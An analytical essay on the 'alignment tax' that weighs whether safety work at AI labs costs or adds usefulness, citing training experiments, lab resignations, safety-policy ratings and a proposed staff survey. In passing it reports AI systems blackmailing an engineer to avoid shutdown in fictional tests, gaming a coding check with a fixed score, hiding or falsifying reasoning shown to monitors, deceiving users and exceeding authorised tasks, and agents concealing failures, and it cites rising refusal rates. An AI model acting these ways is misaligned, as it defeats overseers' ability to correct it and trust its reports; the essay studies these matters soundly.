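To compare delay with lost performance, suppose that the best models gain 12 points a year on some test. A lab that releases two weeks late is then about half a point behind, which is less than many of the performance losses above. But delays accumulate if each model has to wait for the one before it. For a lab that releases four models a year, two weeks per model becomes eight weeks a year, or almost 2 points. The lab can avoid most of that loss by continuing to train the next model while it tests the current one,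 so the delay depends on how a lab organises its work as well as on how long its tests take.

Even a short delay can lose customers to rivals, and those customers may not come back. Nobody outside the labs can quantify this loss, and the labs may not know its size either. OpenAI's acknowledgement, as EconoTimes reported it, included no figure in weeks or dollars.

### Which costs are large

Delay is the part of the alignment tax most likely to be large at a frontier lab today. OpenAI has stopped some of its most important work for days at a time, held back a finished model and acknowledged that its standards slow it down. Performance losses can also be very large, but the clearest example comes from ten minutes of crude training, and the losses seem to be small with better methods. OpenAI also needed little computing power to align GPT-3.

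Several parts of the alignment tax have not been measured publicly, including how much performance today's best commercial models lose, how many useful requests they wrongly refuse, how much staff time goes into safety and how much business labs lose to delays. The tax for fixing hidden faults, such as a model concealing its mistakes, is especially uncertain because most experiments on reasoning models concern refusals.

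Cost framing therefore describes safety work's effect on the schedule fairly accurately, but its effect on the model much less so. An engineer who hears "alignment tax" may not know which effect a manager means, and could easily conclude from a real delay that safety work also makes the model worse.

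## When does alignment work make models more useful?

Alignment work tends to make a model more useful when it teaches the model to do something its users want, such as following their intent or admitting that a task failed. It usually doesn't when someone else benefits, as when a model refuses a paying customer's request, or when the work delays a release. In the best recent experiment, at OpenAI, a model trained to be honest and careful also got better at science and coding. If results like that are typical, a manager who describes all safety work as a cost is wrong about some of it. Researchers disagree about how much they can infer from such results about the alignment tax on far more capable systems.

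### Small models lost and large models gained

Early evidence that alignment work can make models more useful came from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained models of many sizes using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid workers chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each step. Some picked the more helpful answer, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The researchers turned these choices into rewards for training, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT.

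Small models got worse on a wide range of standard tests after alignment training, which the paper calls a "severe" alignment tax. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no worked examples and about the same when it contained a few. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA. The paper shows the scores in graphs and doesn't give exact figures in the text.

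Worked examples show a model what kind of answer someone wants, so the training may mostly have made the models' existing knowledge easier to access. The coding results suggest the same. RLHF involved almost no code, yet it made the largest coding model better at writing short programs. Giving the original coding model a well-chosen prompt worked slightly better. Alignment training therefore helped people who typed a plain question, but a skilled user could have got much of the same benefit without it.

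Bai and colleagues overstated their findings when they answered "an almost-categorical no" to whether alignment training compromises capability, because they also measured a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained only to predict which answers people would find helpful did much worse than chance at predicting which were harmless, and the reverse was also true. The conflict was smaller in larger models. Making harmlessness count ten times as much reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

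Later work suggests that alignment training doesn't always make large models more capable. The reasoning model that lost between 7 and 31 points in the *Safety Tax* experiments had 32 billion parameters, between the two sizes that gained in 2022. But that model was trained only to refuse harmful questions, whereas Bai and colleagues also rewarded helpful answers. What a model is trained to do probably matters at least as much as its size.

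The comparison with a raw model has also become less relevant. Companies now give almost every commercial model some alignment training, partly because customers find raw models hard to use. Labs today have to decide whether to do more alignment training or use the same computing power to train models on maths and code.

### An experiment at OpenAI

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, tested this choice almost directly. The researchers chose fifteen beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about serious harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations, each with its own marking criteria, in twelve fields such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a VIP visit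 in 50 minutes, which would require a software update while most of the robots are working. A good response is to look for a way to avoid the update, or to try it on a few idle robots first.

The researchers compared two models trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. One trained entirely on OpenAI's standard material for reinforcement learning. For the other, they replaced 5% of that material with the new conversations. The comparison therefore accounts for any benefit the second model lost by receiving less standard training.

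The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. On the 16 tests based on real users' data, the average gain was only 3.6 points, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

The researchers also tested general ability:

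| Test | Standard training | With 5% alignment training | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (contest maths) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (realistic software tasks) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The improvements in science and coding are statistically clear, but the other two could easily be due to chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues report only that they found no evidence of lost capability, which seems appropriately cautious. Their error bars reflect variation between test answers, but repeating the same training can also produce different results. I would want to see several pairs of models before attributing the coding gain to alignment.

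The paper doesn't explain why ability rose. Standard training may have taught the first model to cheat. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to improve a program that detects abusive comments, and the automatic test checks only that a score is high enough. The model with standard training suggests making the program report a fixed score without learning anything, whereas the other model explains how to build a better program. If the first model had learned tricks like this instead of real skills, it would do worse on coding tests where the tricks don't work. This explanation is a guess that the experiment didn't test.

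The alignment training also had drawbacks. The model refused a request in 2.7% of everyday conversations, up from 1.5%, which would mean 12,000 more refusals a day for a service with a million daily conversations. It also hedged more. When a user whose eyes itched every spring demanded a definite diagnosis, the model without the training said it was hay fever. The model with it said hay fever was the most likely explanation but that it couldn't be certain online. The hedged answer is more accurate, but the user might well prefer the definite one.

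Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether the conversations themselves had caused the improvement in alignment. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten alignment and health tests, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits had improved on seven. A lab apparently can't get these improvements just by rewarding helpfulness. The comparison didn't cover science or coding, though, so helpfulness rewards might have produced the same gains there.

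### How far good behaviour spreads

A lab needs less alignment training if lessons from one area carry over to others. In another version of the OpenAI experiment, all the new conversations were about health, yet the resulting model was also less likely to cheat on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. It scored 40% for avoiding such cheating, compared with 13.6% for the model with standard training.

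*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding at Anthropic. In fictional tests, the company's Claude models sometimes took drastic action, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much text of this kind, it fell to about 1%.

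The researchers then matched that result with one twenty-eighth as much text, using conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The training therefore never put the model itself in a position to blackmail anyone. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, misbehaviour stayed at 19%.

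These results suggest that good alignment training can take few resources, which lowers what Leike calls the development tax. They aren't evidence that it makes models more useful, because Kutasov and colleagues report how often the models misbehaved, not whether they got better at customers' work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each training run took only about half an hour on a single chip, and the methods reduced the faults "while largely preserving general capability", which amounts to a small tax at most.

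More recently, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December, Lindsey (2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts from Anthropic conflict less than they first appear to. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that training on close copies of a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. They warned that such training makes problems harder to detect without removing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had training of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026)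 found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. Good behaviour can clearly spread to new situations, but researchers can't yet reliably predict when it will.

When training a model to avoid one fault doesn't also fix others, a lab has to find and fix each fault separately. That takes staff time and testing, even if every fix leaves the model just as capable. Alignment training could raise a model's score on every benchmark, and the model could still need two weeks of testing before a launch planned for Friday, because those scores don't show whether it hides mistakes from users.

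### What users would pay for

Alignment work's effect on usefulness is easiest to explain when it teaches a model to follow people's intentions, since that is what customers are paying for. Raters strongly preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 for this reason. Alignment and capability are hard to separate in this case. A chess program that wins more games is more capable and also does more of what its programmers intended.

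Honest reporting of obstacles should also make models more useful. Suppose two equally skilled coding agents each receive 100 tasks and can complete only 80. One reports the 20 failures, and each takes the user half an hour to deal with. The other claims to have finished everything, and each hidden failure takes the user three hours to find and repair. The honest agent therefore saves its user 50 hours.

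In a short demonstration, however, the dishonest agent would appear to complete 100 tasks and the honest one only 80. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why users can benefit from honesty before the company does. A lab that judged its models by first impressions could conclude that honesty made them less capable.

A model that doesn't cheat on tests is more useful to anyone who needs working software. It also helps the lab, because a team doesn't know how capable its models are if they cheat.

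The researcher's test before the Friday launch can't improve the model by itself, so for two weeks it only causes delay. But if it reveals that the model conceals its mistakes, fixing that could make the product more useful. The manager can't know in advance whether the test will lead to such an improvement, so it's easy to count only the delay.

Refusing profitable requests, by contrast, makes a model less useful to the person asking, such as someone who wants help writing scam emails. The people the refusal protects may not be customers. Companies can still benefit indirectly, because few businesses want to offer customers a chatbot that writes abuse. But this gives a company more reason to prevent common, embarrassing harms than rare, catastrophic ones. Refusing to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, could be enormously valuable to the world without affecting sales.

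Extended testing and holding back a release don't make the existing model better at anything. They may save a company from a disaster, but they are still an expense, like an insurance premium.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, made the best-known case for pursuing a negative alignment tax, meaning alignment methods that also make AI more capable. Companies will keep building more powerful AI because so much money depends on it, so AE Studio thinks a safety strategy has to work with that incentive. Even a method with no alignment tax gives developers little commercial reason to adopt it. A method with a negative tax would spread even among developers who cared only about profit, because anyone who refused it would fall behind. Ideally, the safe behaviour would be part of what made the system work, so nobody could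 remove it without losing performance.

AE Studio's main example is RLHF, which makes models less toxic and dangerous. The leading labs all adopted it because their products would be worse without it. Another example is OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that was better at hard problems and also resisted more attempts to make it break its safety rules. This example looks weaker now because, in the *Safety Tax* experiments, training a model to reason made it far more likely to answer harmful questions. So o1's resistance probably depended on both safety training and reasoning.

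AE Studio is most enthusiastic about the more speculative idea of building something like human empathy into AI, so that it considers others' interests when it makes decisions. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has pointed out that competence doesn't require empathy, since some very able people have little compassion. An AI without it could still make its developer a lot of money. AE Studio might reply that people would pay more for an AI they could trust, but nobody has tested that with an AI built this way.

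AE Studio runs a business in this field and researches some of the methods it recommends, so it has an interest in concluding that alignment work makes models more useful. It admits that the argument is speculative, that some trade-offs would remain, and that safetywashing is a real danger.

Commenters objected that the argument merges quantities that can move in opposite directions, such as how much alignment work changes the usefulness of AI on average and how much harder it is to build a safe version of an extremely powerful AI than a dangerous one. For example, RLHF can help a company sell more chatbot subscriptions without much changing the years of extra work that might be needed before an AI could safely run a company unsupervised. AE Studio accepted the distinction but replied that methods that improve both safety and capability would still be worth having.

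Commenters also argued that RLHF is useful because it trains models to be helpful, and that the safety part still makes them less useful. If raters rewarded only helpful answers and ignored harm, the model would probably be at least as capable, and users would complain less about refusals. The conflict that Bai and colleagues measured and the rise in refusals at OpenAI both support this. But OpenAI's experiment with helpfulness rewards suggests that a lab that dropped the safety part would also lose improvements that many users want, such as more accurate medical answers.

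Another objection is that alignment still has an opportunity cost, even when it makes the model better, if the lab could gain more capability by spending the money elsewhere. The experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues partly answers this, because the model whose computing power all went to ordinary training did no better on the ability tests. The experiment can't show what the researchers might have achieved if they had worked on capability instead.

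Much of the disagreement depends on whether developers can separate the profitable part of a method from the safe part. If they can, competition will favour the profitable part alone. AE Studio hopes for methods in which the two are inseparable. RLHF isn't one of them, because a developer can tell raters to ignore harm.

### Trade-offs that remain with better methods

Byrnes also argues that advanced AI will involve some trade-offs between safety and capability whatever method its developers use, and he compares these trade-offs to dials. Developers will have to decide how long to test a system, how much access to give it and how often a person must approve its actions, and the system will usually get less done at more cautious settings. Such a trade-off is therefore a poor reason to reject a safety proposal, because every proposal will have one.

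As models get faster, teams can have much more to gain by skipping human checks. Suppose an agent needs an hour for a task, plus ten minutes while a person checks and approves its plan. Removing the approval would shorten the job by about 14%. If the next model does the same task in ten minutes and the check still takes ten, removing the approval would cut the total time in half.

Byrnes and AE Studio could both be right. A new alignment method might make a model safer and more capable at every setting, but its developers would still have to choose how much capability to trade for safety. AE Studio describes a negative alignment tax in this way, as a shift in the whole trade-off. A lab could therefore benefit greatly from alignment work and still have to decide about the Friday launch.

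The table gives my estimate of how different kinds of safety work affect a model's usefulness to customers. In the last column, I rate the evidence for that effect, not for the effect on safety.

| Kind of safety work | Likely effect on usefulness | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow users' intentions | Clear bonus, at least in larger models | Strong: raters preferred InstructGPT, and Bai and colleagues found higher test scores in large models |
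| Rewarding honesty, caution and similar traits | No loss of ability and perhaps a gain, with slightly more refusals | Moderate: a careful comparison by Jagadeesh and colleagues, at one company |
| Training a model not to game tests | Probably a bonus, especially in coding | Weak to moderate: cheating fell and coding improved in the same experiment, but nobody has shown that one caused the other |
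| Training a model to report obstacles and failures | Bonus for people who rely on the work, but possibly a worse first impression | Weak: mainly reasoning |
| Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour | Unknown | Very weak: Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour, not usefulness |
| Training against specific known faults | Little change | Moderate: Chen and colleagues largely preserved ability while reducing ten faults |
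| Refusing harmful but profitable requests | Loss for the person asking, with some indirect benefit to the company | Strong that a conflict exists, weak on its size |
| Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions | Slower work, and a larger share of the total time as agents get faster | Weak: sound reasoning, but little measurement |
| Testing for longer before release | Delay, with a bonus only if the test leads to a useful repair | Strong that it causes delay, weak on how often it leads to a bonus |
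| Holding back a release | Customers lose the use of the model | Certain in direction, unknown in size |

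## What is known about the priority of safety inside AI labs?

Several current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies put speed or money ahead of safety, or soon will. But both companies have held back a model or delayed training for safety reasons, so the evidence is mixed. The best-known critics mostly blame deadlines, commercial incentives, a lack of expertise and rapid growth. Cost framing isn't among their main complaints, but people may notice a skipped test more easily than a phrase they have heard for years.

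Outsiders learn about a lab mainly from people who have quit and from the company's announcements and published policies. Safety climate, however, depends on the perceptions of ordinary staff, whom outsiders seldom hear from.

### Two resignations from OpenAI

Jan Leike, who had described three kinds of alignment tax, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He criticized the leadership's priorities in posts on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". As evidence, he said that the team he co-led, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people, had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

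Leike's career fits poorly with the simplest version of the case against cost framing. He had analysed alignment as a tax in detail and still cared enough about it to resign. But one alignment researcher is weak evidence, since people who choose that field already think it matters. A product engineer who knows safety testing only as a cause of launch delays might react differently. Leike also joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks, and his statement is now more than two years old, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI today.

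The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes the essay in The Atlantic in which David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI that October. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than the technology needs. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework (the company's policy on severe risks from its models) and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

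Robinson also blamed a lack of expertise. According to a Chinese account of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he couldn't recall meeting any colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a nuclear reactor or preventing a financial collapse. He added that staff were too rushed to consider major changes. If so, the deadlines and the lack of expertise make each other worse, because a team under constant deadlines has little time to learn how a nuclear plant plans its work.

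One of his examples was a training run that set off an alarm. The monitoring system didn't shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. A better-designed system would have stopped it automatically, whatever the staff thought about safety.

Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working and said they "try to make good choices" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). This doesn't fit well with the idea that staff have learned to see safety as unimportant. It is closer to Rasmussen's account of drift, in which nobody decides to be less safe. But Robinson worked on the safety team and may have known its members better than he knew the engineers who found its tests a nuisance.

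Robinson came closest to criticising OpenAI's language when he discussed "iterative deployment", the company's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He called this trial and error, and argued that it guarantees failures that will grow as the systems become more powerful. The term isn't cost framing, because it doesn't describe safety as a loss, but it could still weaken the case for testing before release. If a researcher asked to delay a Friday launch by two weeks for a test, a manager could reply that the team will fix any problem after release, without calling the delay a setback.

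OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. These statements address the complaint about speed but not the one about expertise.

Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, considered how far to trust Robinson as a witness. Robinson isn't a programmer, and his job was to explain the company's models and their risks to outsiders. When he joined in 2023, he doubted both the grandest promises about AI and the warnings of catastrophe, but he came to think he couldn't rule the catastrophes out. That makes him more credible than someone who arrived expecting disaster, although Marshall suspected he had also absorbed some of his employer's assumptions. His job may also have affected his view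 of the deadlines, because someone who writes the safety report for each launch probably sees every project at its most rushed.

### What current staff fear

Current employees have more to lose by speaking publicly than former employees do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

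These people blame incentives and the executives' judgement. Executives and researchers could come to disagree about how serious the risks are even in a company that sincerely puts safety first, because executives may see only summaries of the results that worry the researchers. Before the loss of Columbia, NASA's senior managers and workforce likewise disagreed about how much pressure there was.

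Some of the worry is technical. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff disagree about whether anyone can fix this, and some want the companies to stop training new models. A lab could rank safety above everything else and still not know how to control its best model, so the article is partly about the labs' abilities and only partly about their priorities.

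The employees were also describing what they feared executives would do, rather than a decision executives had made. At least one summary of the Axios report by Mills omits this distinction. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) describes staff as accusing management of putting the race to win above safety.

Two dozen sources are also too few to show how common a view is. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so even if all the sources had worked there, they would have been about one in 200 employees.

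Anthropic's reply to Mills framed safety as a cost. A spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson mentioned the cost to show commitment, since a company that gives up something valuable for safety must think safety matters. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said after the company's stock market debut that month that rapid development and safety don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's staff could therefore hear both framings from their leaders within days. If Zohar is right, they will judge both by what happens the next time a test could delay a launch.

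### Growth at Anthropic

Anthropic is a useful case because it began with an unusually strong concern for safety. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. It had a safety team before it had a product. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The sources were three former employees and two people familiar with the company.

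They attribute the difficulty to growth, and some people now question whether the culture can survive now that the company is public. The company's market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and later fell closer to $1 trillion. Any employee who owns shares has a financial reason to care about the next launch.

Growth could weaken a safety climate even without that incentive. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and needed little persuading that testing mattered. If there were 200 of them and all had stayed, they would now make up at most 4% of the staff. Most newcomers would learn the company's priorities from a manager who might also be new. Since climate depends heavily on the immediate supervisor, a company with hundreds of new supervisors can have many different climates.

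Cost framing may do more harm in these conditions. A new employee who hears safety called a tax but doesn't know that the people who spread the term wanted more alignment work may conclude that the company wants less of it. This is speculation, and nothing in Nolan's reporting shows that it has happened at Anthropic.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". This is joint framing, because it makes safety part of commercial success. But a company would be expected to say this in reply to such an article, so the statement is weak evidence of how managers talk to their teams.

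### Who speaks publicly

People who resign and publish their reasons aren't a random sample of staff. Someone who thinks the company handles safety well has less reason to leave, and an essay about being satisfied would attract few readers.

The number of public resignations is very weak evidence of how many employees think a lab neglects safety, unless we also know how willing they are to speak out. Suppose two labs employ 1,000 people each. At the first, 100 employees think the company neglects safety, and one in ten of them resigns and says so publicly. At the second, 500 employees think so, but only one in fifty of them does the same. Each lab has produced ten public critics, although the concern is five times as common at the second.

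That willingness depends partly on what might happen to them. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as the company's chief futurist in July, replied that the kind of information mattered in deciding whether such a drastic step was justified. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, colleagues with doubts of their own may have become more cautious.

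Money also affects who speaks. Some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much of its stock they had owned and sold, implying that it's easy to raise moral objections after becoming rich. Disclosure would help readers judge a critic's motives, but wealth doesn't make a criticism false. The public does hear more from people who can afford to quit, and perhaps less from recent hires who still depend on their salary.

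Not everyone who leaves OpenAI criticizes its safety culture. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy there, left a few months after Leike. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he welcomed the company's plans to "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes", though that phrase also implies that OpenAI still had work to do. Leike and Brundage had different jobs and may both have been right about what they saw.

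Selection affects both how many people complain and what they complain about. An employee is more likely to resign over a decision that seems reckless than over a manager's habit of calling tests a tax. If that habit gradually made people ask for fewer tests, the people most influenced by it would see nothing to complain about. So the critics' silence on cost framing is only slight evidence that the framing does no harm.

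### Decisions that cost something

A company's decisions are better evidence of its priorities than its statements when safety and commercial interests clearly conflict. The clearest recent example is OpenAI's cancellation in September 2026 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks that users had authorised.

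OpenAI ran the tests, got an unwelcome result and acted on it, even though the product was finished. Anyone at the company who thought alignment tests were a formality had good reason to reconsider. The decision came only days before Robinson's essay and is consistent with it. A company can refuse to release a model that fails its tests and still be too rushed, or too inexperienced, to design tests that catch everything.

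The decision doesn't show how much OpenAI would give up for safety alone, though, because the company also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for earlier incidents with its agents, so another one could have been very expensive. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that carried a small risk of serious harm to other people.

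What the staff learned also depends on what happened afterwards. If the engineers lost a bonus because of the cancelled launch and the people who found the fault got no credit, staff might have learned to avoid finding faults. If managers praised the testers and gave the engineers time to fix the model, staff would be more willing to ask for the next test. OpenAI hasn't published these details.

Anthropic's recent sacrifice is harder to assess. The company told Mills that it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, to improve security. Such a delay can push back every later stage. But the company mentioned it while answering criticism and didn't say how long it lasted, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic lost days or months. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September are somewhat better documented, but they came after models had misbehaved,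 when continuing would have been hard to defend.

### Anthropic's change to its policy on pausing

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened one of its best-known safety promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, had committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The third version no longer commits the company to pausing unilaterally.

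Anthropic justified the new policy by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It also argued that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. The policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports.

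The argument is reasonable. A careful lab that stops work loses its influence over how others build AI, and its customers may move to a rival. But almost any company in a race can make the same argument, and it is strongest when competition is fiercest, which is also when a promise to pause would matter most.

The earlier promise was also weaker than it sounded. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the previous version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. OpenAI's policy has a similar clause. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's commitment to pause a score of 50%, the highest of any company, which OpenAI, Meta and xAI also received.

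This episode is stronger evidence about competition than the resignations are, because the company itself gave competition as its reason. It offers no comparable evidence about the effect of calling safety a cost, since a lab whose managers had never done so would have faced the same rivals and the same choice.

Employees may see a company delay training for security in the same year that it gives up a promise to pause. Like the inconsistent commanders in Zohar and Luria's army study, a company that makes such mixed decisions could leave some staff convinced that safety comes first and others that it doesn't. That would help explain why insiders give such different accounts of the same company.

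### Ratings of published policies

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, which are their published policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, on a scale from 0% (the framework doesn't mention the practice) to 100% (it meets the highest possible standard). Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%.

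The table shows the scores for six practices that bear on how much weight safety gets in a company's decisions.

| Practice | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Making awareness of risk part of daily work | NVIDIA, 75% | 8 of the 12 scored 10% or lower |
| Protecting staff who raise concerns | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Scores varied widely |
| Letting someone challenge management's decisions | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | 7 scored 10% or lower |
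| Having a senior executive responsible for risk | Anthropic, 75% | 8 scored 0% |
| Auditing risk management internally | Microsoft, 50% | 7 scored 0% |
| Setting rules for when a model may go ahead | Six companies, 75% | 10 of the 12 scored 50% or higher |

The companies described how they decide on a release much better than they described who could stop a bad decision. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without the group, and the board of directors can reverse their decision.

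The first row is the most relevant to safety culture. A score of 10% means that a framework barely mentions the practice, so two thirds of the frameworks have almost nothing about making awareness of risk part of everyday work. This doesn't establish that two thirds of the companies have a poor safety culture, because policy documents rarely mention the conversations between managers and their teams that Zohar considers so important.

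High scores need the same caution. NVIDIA earned its 75% by describing regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. Anthropic's 50% came from mandatory security training, which might do little to help a researcher who wants to delay a launch. xAI also received 50%, partly because it might survey employees about important future developments in AI, rather than about whether they have enough time to test a model.

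xAI scored 50% on a separate criterion, "tone from the top", partly because it wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security". If Zohar is right, employees learn little from such statements. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a public summary of a model's abilities and risks, despite promising to share its test results.

They acknowledge their method's limits. They scored what companies had written, so a careless lab with a detailed policy could outscore a careful one that publishes little. They checked whether a framework described a process but not whether the process was any good. Companies may also promise less for legal reasons, because California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. The fines also give companies a reason to keep the promises they make.

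SaferAI had also helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third, as the researchers disclose. People tend to think well of practices they have recommended, though that doesn't mean the score is wrong. Other ratings can give different results. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave the two companies almost identical scores.

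The overall ranking is therefore less useful than knowing what the frameworks leave out. If a framework doesn't say who can challenge the chief executive, an employee who disagrees with a release can't learn from it whom to go to. In its framework, by contrast, Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and rules out contracts that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Employees can at least cite these protections, though outsiders can't tell how well they work.

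### What the EU expects of companies

The European Union has gone further than most regulators in treating culture as part of risk management. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to promote a "healthy risk culture" among the people who manage the most serious risks.

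The code lists some signs of such a culture. Leaders should communicate the company's safety framework clearly to staff, and staff should be able to question decisions about risk. Incentives should discourage excessive risk-taking, and people who assess risks should be independent enough to avoid bias. Anonymous surveys should find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and are familiar with the framework.

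This list covers both what leaders say and what the company rewards, so it doesn't rest on the assumption that better communication is enough. But a company could satisfy it fairly easily on paper, because the indicators are examples and the measure doesn't require a company to publish its survey results. An engineer might also feel comfortable raising a concern and know where to send it, but have no time to run the test that would settle it. A company would have to ask about work-safety tension to find that out.

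### Three questions for a release team

A lab could adapt the railway research with little effort. The statements below are based on three ideas that Morrow and colleagues included in their concept of work-safety tension. Team members would rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and higher scores would mean more tension.

| Idea from the railway survey | Statement for a team that releases AI models |
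|---|---|
| Job duties interfere with working safely | "My other work often keeps me from testing models as carefully as I would like." |
| The pace of work makes safety difficult | "When a launch is close, we don't have time to investigate worrying test results." |
| Risk is a normal part of the job | "Releasing a model with unanswered safety questions is a normal part of working here." |

Nobody has tested these statements, so a lab should first ask a few engineers how they understand them. One engineer might take "worrying" to mean a failed test, while another might take it to mean a strange sentence in a transcript. The third statement, like its railway equivalent, may partly measure how hazardous a team's work is, so the lab should report it separately instead of averaging it with the other two.

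A team might have no trouble three months before a launch and a great deal in the final week, so the lab could ask the same questions at both times. In a team of ten, one person changing their mind moves the result by ten percentage points, and a manager may be able to guess who it was. Someone outside the team should therefore collect the answers, and the lab should look for patterns over several launches before drawing conclusions.

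The lab could then compare the answers with its records of how many planned tests each team shortened or skipped and how many doubts its members reported. This would avoid the railway survey's reliance on workers' reports of their own behaviour.

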